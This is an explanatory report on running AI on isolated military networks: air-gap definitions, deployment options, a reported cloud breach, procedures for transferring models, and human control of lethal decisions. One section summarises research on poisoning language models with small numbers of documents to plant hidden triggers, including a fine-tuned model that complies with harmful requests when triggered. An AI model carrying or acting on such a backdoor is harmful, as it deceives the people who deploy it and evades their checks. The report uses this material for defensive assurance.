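# Air-gapped AI in defence: running it, assuring it, and keeping people in command of lethal decisions

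## Isolated networks, military AI and human control: the basic terms

Armed forces run some of their artificial intelligence on computer networks that have no connection to the public internet. The software includes language models, which summarise reports and answer questions about them, and image-recognition systems, which pick out vehicles or buildings in pictures from drones and satellites. Isolation protects secret material from theft over a network and lets a unit keep working when an enemy jams or cuts its links. But a model on an isolated network becomes outdated because nobody can update it from outside, and it has to run on whatever machines are in the building or vehicle. The company that made it also cannot see how it behaves or correct it when it goes wrong.

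Some of this software helps to choose what a force will attack, which raises the largely separate question of who decides to use lethal force and who answers for the decision. People use the terms for both network isolation and human control loosely. This matters in practice because "air-gapped" and "human in the loop" can each make an arrangement sound safer than it is.

### What an air gap is

A system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to less trusted networks, so data moves between them only by controlled transfer. In the simplest case, someone copies a file to a disk, checks it for malicious software, carries the disk to the other machine and loads the file.

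The official US definition of an air gap comes from the Committee on National Security Systems, a government body that sets security rules for classified computers. CNSS (2015) requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data passes between them only manually, under human control. A link that moves files automatically every night does not qualify, however thoroughly it checks them.

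The same glossary also contains a looser sense, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces online. In NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, "air gap" is the common name for the place where an appropriate authority reviews a system's output before it reaches anyone else. In this sense, the review creates the gap, regardless of physical connections. Two officials can therefore both call a system air-gapped but mean different arrangements. Judging such a claim requires asking what crosses the boundary, in which direction and by what means.

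### Separate networks and the traffic between them

Thousands of people in an armed force need to share the same secret material, so forces build separate networks instead of isolating single computers. The basic unit is the enclave, a network with one security level, one set of rules and one responsible authority. CNSS adds that a single, continuous security perimeter surrounds it. Inside the perimeter, machines exchange data much as they would in any office.

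The American networks show how this works on a large scale. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) manages the Pentagon's long-distance communications, and the services in DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide* include data networks at three levels:

| Network | Material it carries |
|---|---|
| NIPRNet | Sensitive but unclassified |
| SIPRNet | Secret |
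| JWICS | Top Secret, and "sensitive compartmented information" |

Officials mark information Secret if its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence divided into compartments, and even people with a Top Secret clearance may see only the compartments they have been admitted to.

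NIPRNet connects to the internet through controlled access points, and the owner of a system that needs to exchange data with the outside may first have to register that need on a list of permitted traffic. SIPRNet and JWICS are separate from the public internet but not completely isolated. Secret traffic can travel over the same cables and satellite links as less sensitive traffic, with strong encryption at each end to keep it separate. DISA's standard services also include equipment for passing data from one classification level to another. By the strict definition, a network with such equipment has no air gap at that point. Most of the military networks that people call air-gapped are separate networks joined to others by controlled transfers.

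Because the networks are separate, an analyst who works at two levels usually has two computers, or one screen and keyboard with a switch between two machines. To quote an unclassified file in a Secret report, the analyst needs a copy of the file on the Secret side. Likewise, an AI model on NIPRNet cannot lawfully receive a Secret report, so a force that wants the model at all three levels ordinarily needs three installations.

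A cross-domain solution is approved equipment that checks data and passes it between networks of different security levels. CNSS uses the term for both manual and automatic transfer, and for devices that let a person view another network from the same desk. When data crosses, the equipment checks it against a policy written in advance, which may cover the sender, file format, security label and known malicious code. One old tool is the "dirty word list", a list of words that may not pass. A search for "secret" also finds "secretary", so administrators can pair the dirty word list with a list of harmless words.

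Moving data up, from a less secret network to a more secret one, is usually easier than moving it down. The main danger in moving data up is bringing in something malicious with it. Moving data down risks a leak, and several people may have to approve it. An AI model and its documents can therefore go onto the more secret network with moderate effort, but records of how the model performed are much harder to get out.

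A force can also use a data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* defines as a device that allows data to travel only one way. The hardware alone is seldom enough, because ordinary network programs expect a reply confirming that each message arrived, and no reply can come back across a diode. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* therefore also includes software that copies databases across and imitates the system that would normally reply. A diode pointing into a Secret network can let drone imagery in without letting any data out. It is still an automatic connection, so it too falls outside the strict definition of an air gap.

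This equipment, and any AI system behind it, needs an authority to operate before it can be switched on. An authority to operate is a named official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system on a given network. Under the CNSS definition, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the organisation's operations and assets, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. DISA requires such a decision before an enclave connects to its network, and the decision has an end date.

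A decision to accept a risk is only as good as the evidence behind it. That evidence should provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will do what it should and not what it should not. CNSS defines assurance more narrowly, as grounds for confidence that a system's security controls work. This definition is too narrow for AI, because a language model with faultless security controls can still misreport the document it summarises. An official who has seen only the security evidence has learned nothing about how accurately the model summarises.

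### Models, weights and what the developer can see

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, together with a much smaller program that calculates with them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone can therefore carry the whole model into a secure building, or steal it from one, on a single drive.

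Training sets the model's weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, is a far smaller job. The program turns the user's input into numbers, calculates with the weights and turns the result into text or a label on a picture. An isolated headquarters normally needs only inference, because someone else has trained the model elsewhere.

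Running a model does not change its weights. It does not learn new facts from users' questions, and its information stops where its training data stopped. Users can give a language model newer documents along with a question, and it can use them in its answer. An image-recognition system is harder to update. If an enemy starts to use a vehicle that was absent from the training pictures, the system may keep missing or mislabelling it until someone installs new weights.

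An open-weight model has published weights, so anyone can run it on their own machines, though its training data may not be public. A force can download the model, check the file and install it on an isolated network without involving the developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model, usually over the internet. To use a closed model on an isolated network, a force needs an agreement for the developer, or a cloud company that works with it, to place a copy of the weights inside the network's boundary.

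A developer receives telemetry over the internet, which is the usage and fault data that a running system sends back. The developer may notice from this data that a new version gives worse answers, or that a customer is using the model for something the contract forbids, and can then repair the model or cut off the customer. On an isolated network, telemetry leaves only if somebody clears it for release and transfers it. This is true of both closed and open models. A contract may still bind the force, but the developer can no longer check in the usual way whether the force is complying.

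### Recommendation, attack and the person in the loop

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends, while a person decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person, though governments define the term in different ways. The same image-recognition model can serve in both. It can mark a truck on a screen for an officer to look at, or, if engineers connect it to the steering of a munition, its output may determine which truck the munition hits.

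A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop if a person watches and can stop an attack. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, while one with a human on the loop does. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, for example, has a human on the loop. It fires at incoming missiles faster than a crew could approve each shot, and the crew can switch it off.

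Neither phrase describes how well the person does the job. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who has approved four hundred sound recommendations may barely look at the next one, yet still formally be in the loop.

Human command, a more demanding idea than either, means that a named person with authority sets the purpose and limits of an attack, decides on the use of force and answers for it. A junior operator who presses "approve" on a list that others drew up, for a purpose nobody explained, is in the loop, but that alone is not human command. Answering for an attack is partly a legal matter. Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a software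 fault is not in itself a crime.

Whether a system is air-gapped does not indicate how much force it controls or whether it can kill. A language model on SIPRNet may only summarise documents, while a drone with a live radio link to its operator may carry software that guides a weapon.

Isolation can affect the use of force by removing the developer's oversight. Once the model is on an isolated network, its developers, who know it best, cannot see its errors. If the model recommends targets, any error the military fails to notice goes straight to the officers who approve attacks.

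Isolation may instead remove the operator's link to the weapon. This happens mostly at the tactical edge, meaning vehicles, aircraft, ships and field posts where computing power is limited and links often fail. Nobody chooses isolation there; jamming, distance or terrain imposes it. If the weapon needs a person's approval for each engagement, a broken link stops it from attacking. If the person is only on the loop, the weapon can carry on without receiving an order to stop, unless its designers made it halt when the link drops. CNSS's general term for such designs is "fail safe", meaning that when something fails, the system shuts functions down in a way that protects specified data, property and life. An enemy who can jam the link can then disable a fail-safe weapon, which gives forces a reason to want weapons that need no link at all.

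### An invented headquarters

Suppose a headquarters has 200 analysts on an isolated Secret network. At busy times, 50 of them use a language model at once to summarise reports and search the headquarters' files. On the same network, an image-recognition system analyses drone and satellite images and recommends 1,000 possible targets a day for officers to review. The figures are invented round numbers, chosen to make the calculations easy.

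Both are decision-support systems. The image-recognition system has no connection to any weapon, and each recommendation waits until an officer accepts or rejects it, so the officers are in the loop. Data enters the network only by controlled transfer. The developers of the two models have no connection to the network and receive no telemetry.

The language model mainly places demands on the hardware, which has to produce answers for 50 people at once. The image-recognition system places demands on the officers, who receive 1,000 recommendations a day, or one every 86 seconds, day and night. An analyst misled by a bad summary may still catch the mistake by opening the original report, but a mistaken recommendation that an officer accepts can end in an attack on the wrong people.

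## Choosing how far to isolate the system

Before installing a model at such a headquarters, armed forces must decide where its computers will stand and what they may connect to. They have roughly four options. They can rent space in an accredited government cloud, meaning shared data centres whose security the government has checked, or use a cloud region (a group of data centres) with no internet connection. They can also put servers in a room inside their own enclave, or give a unit a self-contained device to carry.

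Each step down this list generally gives outsiders fewer ways in and leaves the force more of the work. New models also arrive later, or not at all. The boundaries between the options are blurred because vendors sell the same product in more than one form, so anyone judging a proposal should ask where the machines are and who has administrator rights over them.

### An accredited government cloud

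The US Air Force opened Cloud One, its main shared cloud, in 2017. ExecutiveGov's *AFLCMC’s Cloud One Boosts DAF Cloud Migration Efforts* (2024) describes it as a platform that the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center built on commercial clouds from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Applications that move there inherit its existing security controls, so their owners have fewer to build and document before an official grants an authority to operate. As of 2024, about 25 to 30 applications were moving each year.

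The Pentagon grades clouds by impact level. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified material, and Level 6 covers Secret material. According to Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini*, Google's authorisation for Cloud One is at Levels 4 and 5, so Google's part of the platform cannot handle Secret reports.

This option requires the least from the force and offers the widest choice of models. The cloud companies replace broken hardware and load new models, so the unit needs people who understand its own application but nobody who can rebuild a server. Accreditation gives some protection against poor configuration and weak access controls. But users reach the cloud over a network that an intruder may also be able to use, and they lose access to the model when the link fails.

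### A cloud region with no internet connection

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated Top Secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model. A Microsoft executive claimed it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Microsoft announced that the system was live before the agencies had tested and accredited it.

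Other companies followed, and by May 2025 Google was offering its Gemini models at the Secret and Top Secret levels, according to Palmer's Google announcement, *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (2025). In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI services on classified networks. An unnamed US official described the terms as similar to those OpenAI and xAI had accepted, according to Geo News' *Google signs deal with Pentagon allowing use of its AI services* (2026).

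The provider's staff usually run such a region. Google says it houses and manages its isolated platform itself, in its own data centres or in forward locations. The force needs few engineers of its own, but it depends on the provider's employees, who need security clearances and have administrator rights over everything on the platform.

The region protects against attack from the internet, but analysts reach it over a long-distance government network and lose access if that connection fails. It also trails the public cloud in capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, about 14 months before the intelligence agencies' version went live.

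### A server room inside the enclave

The force can instead keep the machines in its own building. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes this process for Google's product. Google surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, then draws up a design. A hardware company delivers the racks. Staff bring the software in on a portable drive and check that the files have not changed on the way. They also have to bring in the manuals, because nobody inside can go online.

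An air-gapped system needs cleared staff on site to replace failed parts, install updates, manage accounts and read the logs. The force can pay the vendor to do some of this work, but it cannot count on remote help. Google warns in its documentation that the usual software channel for requesting support may not be available.

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which does technical work for the country's defence ministry, was an early adopter of Gemini on its own premises, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Google released an air-gapped version and a trial of a connected one at the same time, so early adoption does not establish that the centre's system is isolated.

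Models also arrive late on Google's air-gapped platform. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models, to the public in May 2026 (Engadget, *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'*, 2026). Air-gapped customers got it about five months later, in late October (Lagonsin, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, 2026). Google had already introduced a successor, 3.6 Flash, on 21 July (Doshi, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, 2026). The delay may matter little for summarising reports, but it could matter a good deal for work at the limit of what models can do, such as writing complex software.

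The same October update added a trial version of a search tool that answers questions about a site's own text, audio and video. A force that wants such a feature has to check that the security approval covers it. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services that DISA's provisional Level 6 authorisation covers, but the site still needs its own authority to operate.

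Forces that want to depend less on a provider can buy servers and install open-weight models themselves. In April 2025 Google Cloud argued that assembling the hardware and software this way adds work and complexity. It does take extra work, although Google has an interest in saying so because it sells the alternative.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, and the chip company NVIDIA offer something in between. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the product they announced in June 2026, which lets agencies run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on their own machines, train them further on their own data and own the resulting weights. Palantir's software handles installation, access rights and record-keeping. The announcement named no agency that had deployed the product, so it shows what is for sale but not how well it works.

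An agency that owns a model's weights and retrains them has a version that nobody else has tested, so it needs staff who can tell whether the new version is worse than the old one. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so weights trained on Secret reports need the same protection as the reports.

### A self-contained device

The smallest option is a computer that a unit can carry or bolt into a vehicle. Google's air-gapped appliance comes in a rugged case and can stay disconnected indefinitely. Palmer lists tools on it for transcribing speech, translating, and reading text in pictures, but does not list Gemini. The US Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office, which uses Google's technology for aircraft maintenance, was an early customer, according to TechRadar's *Google Cloud unveils its most rugged and tough deployment to date*. The contractor GDIT has also built portable systems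 on Google's technology, and iHLS reports that a US Air Force exercise included a trial of such tools.

In July 2026 BigBear.ai, an American defence software company, announced a device that illustrates how isolation reduces capability. ExecutiveBiz reports that the device can hold material up to Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information, but names no customer for it. Users with a connection can reach models in the cloud, where the company's customers have a broad catalogue. Offline, the platform keeps its core functions, which run on models stored in the device. Since the device can work either way, an official who approves it as air-gapped has to make sure that nobody connects it later.

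At a still smaller scale, the AI can run on a processor inside the equipment itself. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* gives the example of a drone that classifies objects in its camera feed and adjusts its flight path without waiting for a response from the cloud.

A device of this kind keeps working when every link is down, and nobody can reach it over a network while it is disconnected. The people who run it are usually soldiers with other jobs, so it has to start, recover from faults and report its condition without an engineer present. An enemy can also capture the device along with the weights and documents inside, a risk that a guarded server room mostly avoids. The force therefore has to encrypt the storage and limit what each device holds.

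### Which threats an air gap stops

An air gap stops an intruder who has only an internet connection. It also stops leakage to the provider, because the stored record of questions and answers stays inside the isolated network. Otherwise, a provider could read that record or use it to train a later model. People often misunderstand how this leakage would happen. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told Manson that the model in the Top Secret cloud was static, so that it could not learn from secret questions and later reveal them, but no model learns merely by answering questions.

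An air gap slows an attacker who uses infected drives or discs, but does not stop them. In 2008 agent.btz, a malicious program, spread from an infected flash drive through US military computers, including classified ones. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, crossed into an Iranian nuclear plant with no internet connection and damaged its machinery. ProjectSauron, a spying program, took data out of isolated computers and went unnoticed for about five years until 2016. All three crossed the gap on portable drives. The attackers needed more than a remote attack requires, namely patience and someone to carry a drive, but that person could be careless rather than disloyal.

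Compromised suppliers are a similar problem. An isolated site still installs software from outside suppliers, and the check on arrival confirms only that the file matches the one the supplier issued, so malicious code already in that file gets through. Because fixes arrive by hand, isolated machines also tend to run older software with known weaknesses, and malicious code that gets in may spread more easily than it would on a well-maintained connected network.

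An air gap does not protect against insiders. An analyst with a clearance can misuse a language model as easily as paper files, and faster. The software can also expose documents by accident. Many language-model systems search a collection of files and pass the relevant ones to the model along with the question. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) explains that if the search ignores access rights, the model may answer from a document the user is not cleared to see. Ron Wilcom, of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, recommends labelling every item in the index and filtering the items by the user's access rights. He prefers this to splitting the files into separate stores, which can deprive the model of useful context.

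The air gap also does not improve the model itself. A model that mistakes buses for missile launchers will make the same mistake on an isolated system, and a wrong grid reference in a report is still wrong after a careful transfer. The AI developer Anthropic has raised a related problem in arguing against the use of its models in battle. A language model may invent information when data is wrong or missing, according to Washington Technology's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026). Isolation can make this worse by delaying the missing data.

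### The reported breach of Cloud One

In late November 2026 Reuters, citing five anonymous sources, reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, a major US Air Force cloud platform. ABP Live's *US Air Force’s Major Cloud Platform Hacked* gives a full account of the report. The hackers used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud that starts, stops and configures everything else. The platform's applications include one that combines air defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

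Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took any data. The Defense Department has not confirmed the attack, and an official complained that the reporting drew on leaked information (Bernstein, 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*).

The Air Force stopped the transfer of further applications to the platform, and some administrators lost their rights. It also blocked updates to applications already there, so staff could not install fixes even as companies were disclosing serious new vulnerabilities. For a time, users of a connected cloud had the same difficulty with updates as users of an isolated network, but without the protection of isolation.

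The case supports isolation up to a point. Cloud One follows the "zero trust" approach, in which every user and machine must prove they are authorised to use each resource, even inside the network, but the hackers reportedly still got in. An air gap would have blocked them if they came in over the internet, but the published accounts do not describe their route. TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* describes another recent intrusion, in which apparently Chinese hackers got into an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use for intelligence analysis.

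But Cloud One also concentrated a great deal in one place. A large isolated cloud has a control plane too, and an insider or an infected update that reached it could affect every application at once. Several smaller enclaves would limit that damage but would need more administrators and more copies of every model. Nobody can compare the two designs by counting breaches in the news, because a force has strong reasons to keep quiet about a break-in on a Top Secret network and few outsiders could notice one.

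### Isolation for secrecy and isolation by jamming

The invented headquarters cut itself off on purpose. At the tactical edge, the enemy or the terrain cuts the links, and *Future-Proofing the Tactical Edge* (2025) notes that poor infrastructure can too. Equipment in both places has to work without a connection, so vendors often sell one product for both, but the designs should differ in almost everything else.

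Designers of a secret enclave know that it will never connect to the outside. To keep it isolated, they remove wireless hardware, control every drive and treat any path out as a possible leak. They can count on steady power and large machines. A jammed unit, by contrast, wants its connection back. Its equipment has to detect a lost link, continue with what it has, save the results and send them as soon as a link returns.

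Andreas Hellander describes such a design in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*. He heads Scaleout, which sells systems for this purpose. A cut-off device keeps using the last model approved for it and stores its detections until it can transmit them. If one of the computers that collect results fails, the devices switch to another. Hellander concedes that a central system has advantages, such as a shared picture of the battlefield and one clear place to approve models. But losing a single link or building can remove much of the force's capability. TechRadar also reports that Palantir has begun to deploy shipping containers full of NVIDIA hardware as an alternative to large data centres, which are easy targets for cheap missiles.

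The US Marine Corps has been working on this problem for several years. In 2023 Russell Meade, executive director of its cyber command, said that Marines under attack on small islands would need small, separate networks that they could restart first, with the cloud following later (Breaking Defense, 2023). A year later Colonel Jason Quinter, who then led its Project Dynamis, called the cloud "the critical requirement" for the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and forces. By 2025 the Corps was planning a survey to help it balance cloud computing against on-site computers (Breaking Defense, 2025).

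In July 2026 Washington Technology reported that Project Dynamis would evaluate software from Ditto, a company whose product lets phones, radios and drones pass data directly to one another over any available connection, including Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. In an ordinary system, devices exchange data through a server, so two Marines standing side by side cannot share a map if neither of their devices can reach the server. Ditto says it has run experiments with US special operations and Nordic forces.

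The evaluation does not amount to a purchase, and most of the case for the software comes from a Ditto executive. Marine Corps documents describe tests with "degraded or denied" communications, but Washington Technology found little detail on whether any test cut off the cloud itself. The software also only moves data, so a device on the local network still has to hold a model and have enough power to run it. The model's supplier has to permit this too. OpenAI's military contracts, for example, do not permit it for fully autonomous weapons.

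Security staff would remove Bluetooth and Wi-Fi from any machine meant for a secret server room, but a platoon under the same rule could not share what its equipment found. At one of the Marines' Dynamis exercises, systems automatically sent unclassified data to more secure networks, according to DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*. Those networks are therefore not strictly air-gapped, though they may keep working when the cloud is out of reach.

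### The choice for the invented headquarters

Suppose that the headquarters, with its 50 simultaneous users of the language model, must also be able to work for several days without its long-distance lines, and that it has a few cleared engineers and a room with enough power and cooling.

| Option | Secret reports allowed? | Works if long-distance lines fail? | Serves 50 people at once? | Decision |
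|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited cloud at Level 4 or 5 | No | No | Yes | Use only for unclassified training and trials |
| Isolated cloud region at Secret | Yes | No | Yes | Reserve, if the server room fails |
| Server room inside the enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Main system for both models |
| Self-contained device | Yes, if authorised for Secret | Yes | Unlikely | Fallback for a few analysts |

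The decision depends most on whether the headquarters has engineers on site who can maintain a server room. If it doesn't, the isolated region would be safer, but the headquarters would lose access to its models whenever the line failed.

Being on site also helps the language model more than the image-recognition system. The language model can go on searching and summarising the files already in the building, but the image-recognition system will soon have no new images to analyse if drone and satellite images normally arrive over the lines that have failed. The headquarters therefore needs a second way to bring images in, such as a local drone team that delivers its recordings on a disk.

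## Bringing models and updates across the gap

The invented headquarters will run both its models in a server room inside the Secret enclave, so every model, security patch and reference document has to come in by controlled transfer. To bring in a new model, staff obtain the files, record their origin, check and scan them, and test them on a separate network. They then carry the files across the gap, check them again, obtain authority to operate, and install the new version while keeping the old one. These steps are good at catching damaged, incomplete or altered files, but much worse at catching a model that learned something harmful in training.

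### Obtaining the files and recording their origin

Besides the weights and the program that runs them, a site needs drivers for the chips and a tokeniser, which turns text into numbers. A cloud provider also supplies software for monitoring, user identity, access policy and audit. Galpin-Swan points out in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* (2026) that an isolated site has to build all of this inside the boundary. He works for DXC Technology, which sells such engineering, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, components are easy to overlook, because many AI programs download small files the first time they start, which nobody notices until the program hangs or reports a network error on an isolated machine.

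For every file, staff record the maker, version, source, date obtained and licence. Open-weight models need particular care because anyone can publish an altered copy under a similar name. Volunteers also often publish compressed copies that fit on smaller machines, and an engineer may download one by mistake. Staff can catch this by comparing the file with the developer's published releases.

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction in force since 8 September, requires machine-readable evidence of the components, build process and security of all software on the department's networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The evidence includes a software bill of materials, which lists every component, and a chain of custody that a computer can verify. Before adopting outside software, staff must consider how long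 its maker will support it, how trustworthy the source is and whether a hostile state could influence the project. For open-source software, they must also look at who controls changes to the code.

The instruction fits programs better than models. Its definition of covered software mentions firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, but not weights. The instruction requires a record of models, versions and significant datasets only for AI that developers use to write or test software. Developers remain accountable for any code that AI writes for them, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, as Harper reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). A headquarters would do well to keep the same record of versions and significant datasets for the models it runs.

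The record also lets staff find a model again. In early 2026, after Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from all national security systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August. A unit needs a list of which machines hold which weights to carry out or reverse such an order reliably.

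### Checking and scanning

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Staff calculate the hash of the file they received and compare it with the one the developer published. A digital signature also proves who issued the file. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

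A mismatch usually means that the download was incomplete or corrupted, and downloading the file again fixes it. If the second copy gives the same wrong hash, someone may have replaced the file. A matching hash can also mislead, because an intruder who replaced a file on a web page could have replaced the hash beside it. Staff should therefore get the developer's public key by a separate route.

Virus scanners then look for malicious code. Programs and drivers need scanning most, but some weights files need it too. Python's older "pickle" format can carry instructions that the computer executes as soon as someone loads the file. The newer "safetensors" format holds only numbers and their descriptions, so a force can refuse pickle files. Scanners mostly recognise code that has already been reported, so they can miss new malicious code. The first sign of it may be a program that tries to open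 a connection it doesn't need.

### Trying the model on a staging network

A staging network copies the enclave's hardware and software but holds no secret material. Staff install the model there exactly as they will inside the enclave, watch which connections it attempts, and confirm that it starts and answers. They also turn off the randomness in its output and save its answers to a fixed set of questions, so they can compare them with its answers after the move. Separate performance tests assess whether the answers are good enough for the job.

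Staging misses faults when the staging machines don't match the air-gapped ones. If they have more memory or newer drivers, a model can pass in staging and then crash on the air-gapped network. An internet connection on the staging network hides missing files, because the program downloads them without warning, so staff should cut the connection before the trial.

### Crossing the gap and verifying again

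Staff can carry the files on a portable drive or send them through a data diode. A drive should be new, encrypted and reserved for this work. Once someone has plugged it into a Secret computer, staff should treat it as Secret and never take it back across the gap. Reusing drives can let malware cross the gap, as Stuxnet did.

Since no reply can cross a diode, the software sends extra data from which the receiving side can rebuild small losses. A larger loss results in a wrong hash at the end. Staff can split a file of about a terabyte into 105 pieces of 10 gigabytes, each with its own hash, so that they need to resend only the damaged pieces. Resending one piece takes 80 seconds at one gigabit per second. Someone on the receiving side has to request it by telephone or in writing.

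Inside, staff calculate the hashes again and compare them with a list that arrived separately. A list on the same drive proves little, since anyone who altered the files on the way could have altered the list too. Signature checks can also fail on a good file because an isolated computer cannot check online whether a certificate is still valid. Staff who see this error often learn to click past it, which is dangerous, so it is better to bring in current certificate lists with each transfer.

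### Authority to operate, installation and rollback

According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, a team seeking an authority to operate puts in place security controls selected from NIST's catalogue, and an assessor examines them. The team also assembles evidence for the authorising official on matters such as access control, incident response and keeping the service going after a failure.

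During a long wait for authorisation, the developer may release a newer version and someone may install it instead, so the model in use is not the one the official approved. Staff can catch this if the authorisation includes the hash of the approved weights and they compare it with the hash of the weights on the server.

The new instruction lists rollback and recovery among the security requirements that software has to meet. Keeping the old version of a model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes another terabyte of storage, which is cheap. Staff also have to keep the old program, drivers and settings. Rollback can still fail if the new version has converted stored data into a form the old one cannot read, and staff usually discover this during an emergency. They should therefore rehearse the rollback and note which security weaknesses it would bring back.

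### Why document filters cannot judge weights

A cross-domain solution can screen a document by its readable content. It can check the format, size and signature of a model's weights file, but it cannot determine how the model will behave.

The model's behaviour comes from all 70 billion of its numbers together when it runs, and no single number is malicious. A filter that checks against a word list therefore has nothing to find, and a human reviewer would do no better.

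Checking a model's hash does not show whether the model learned something harmful in training. The developer calculates the hash after training, so a harmful model still has a valid hash and signature.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker poisons a model by adding chosen text to its training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

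Earlier researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

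They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

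The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 per cent. The researchers measured damage by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

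In a further experiment, the researchers continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The poisoned model scored about as well as a clean one on standard tests, and phrases resembling the trigger seldom had the same effect.

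The study has limits that matter to a military buyer. Gibberish is easy to teach, but a subtler behaviour, such as leaving a certain unit out of summaries, might need more examples. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest models today. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive later safety training, and they describe previous findings on this as inconclusive. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiments covered language models, so they provide little evidence about the headquarters' image-recognition system.

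Even if a backdoor is unlikely, the buyer will find it hard to test for one. A trigger made of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000 has eight trillion possibilities, and trying them all at one per second would take about 250,000 years. Trying a phrase close to the right one would probably give no warning either. The researchers list detection among the problems that still need work, though better methods of finding triggers may come.

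A buyer can ask the developer how it filtered its training data and make the answer part of the contract. Further training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, though nobody can say by how much, and it produces a new version that needs its own tests. Staff can also check important answers against a second model from another developer and look into any disagreement, but this is weaker protection than it seems because both models probably learned from much of the same web text. The most dependable measure is to limit what the model can do. If it can only write a summary that an analyst checks against the originals, a backdoor can do less harm than in a system that can send orders or delete files.

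A force that fine-tunes a model on its own files faces a risk that civilian companies seldom do, because intelligence files contain a lot of text written by the enemy. An enemy that knows someone is collecting its messages could plant documents among them, and the fine-tuning results suggest that adding more clean files would not dilute their effect much.

### How long transfer and approval take

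The transfer time is the model's size in bytes, multiplied by eight to get bits, then divided by the speed of the line in bits per second. A model with 1.05 trillion weights at one byte each is 8.4 trillion bits, which takes 8,400 seconds to transfer at one gigabit per second.

| Model | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |
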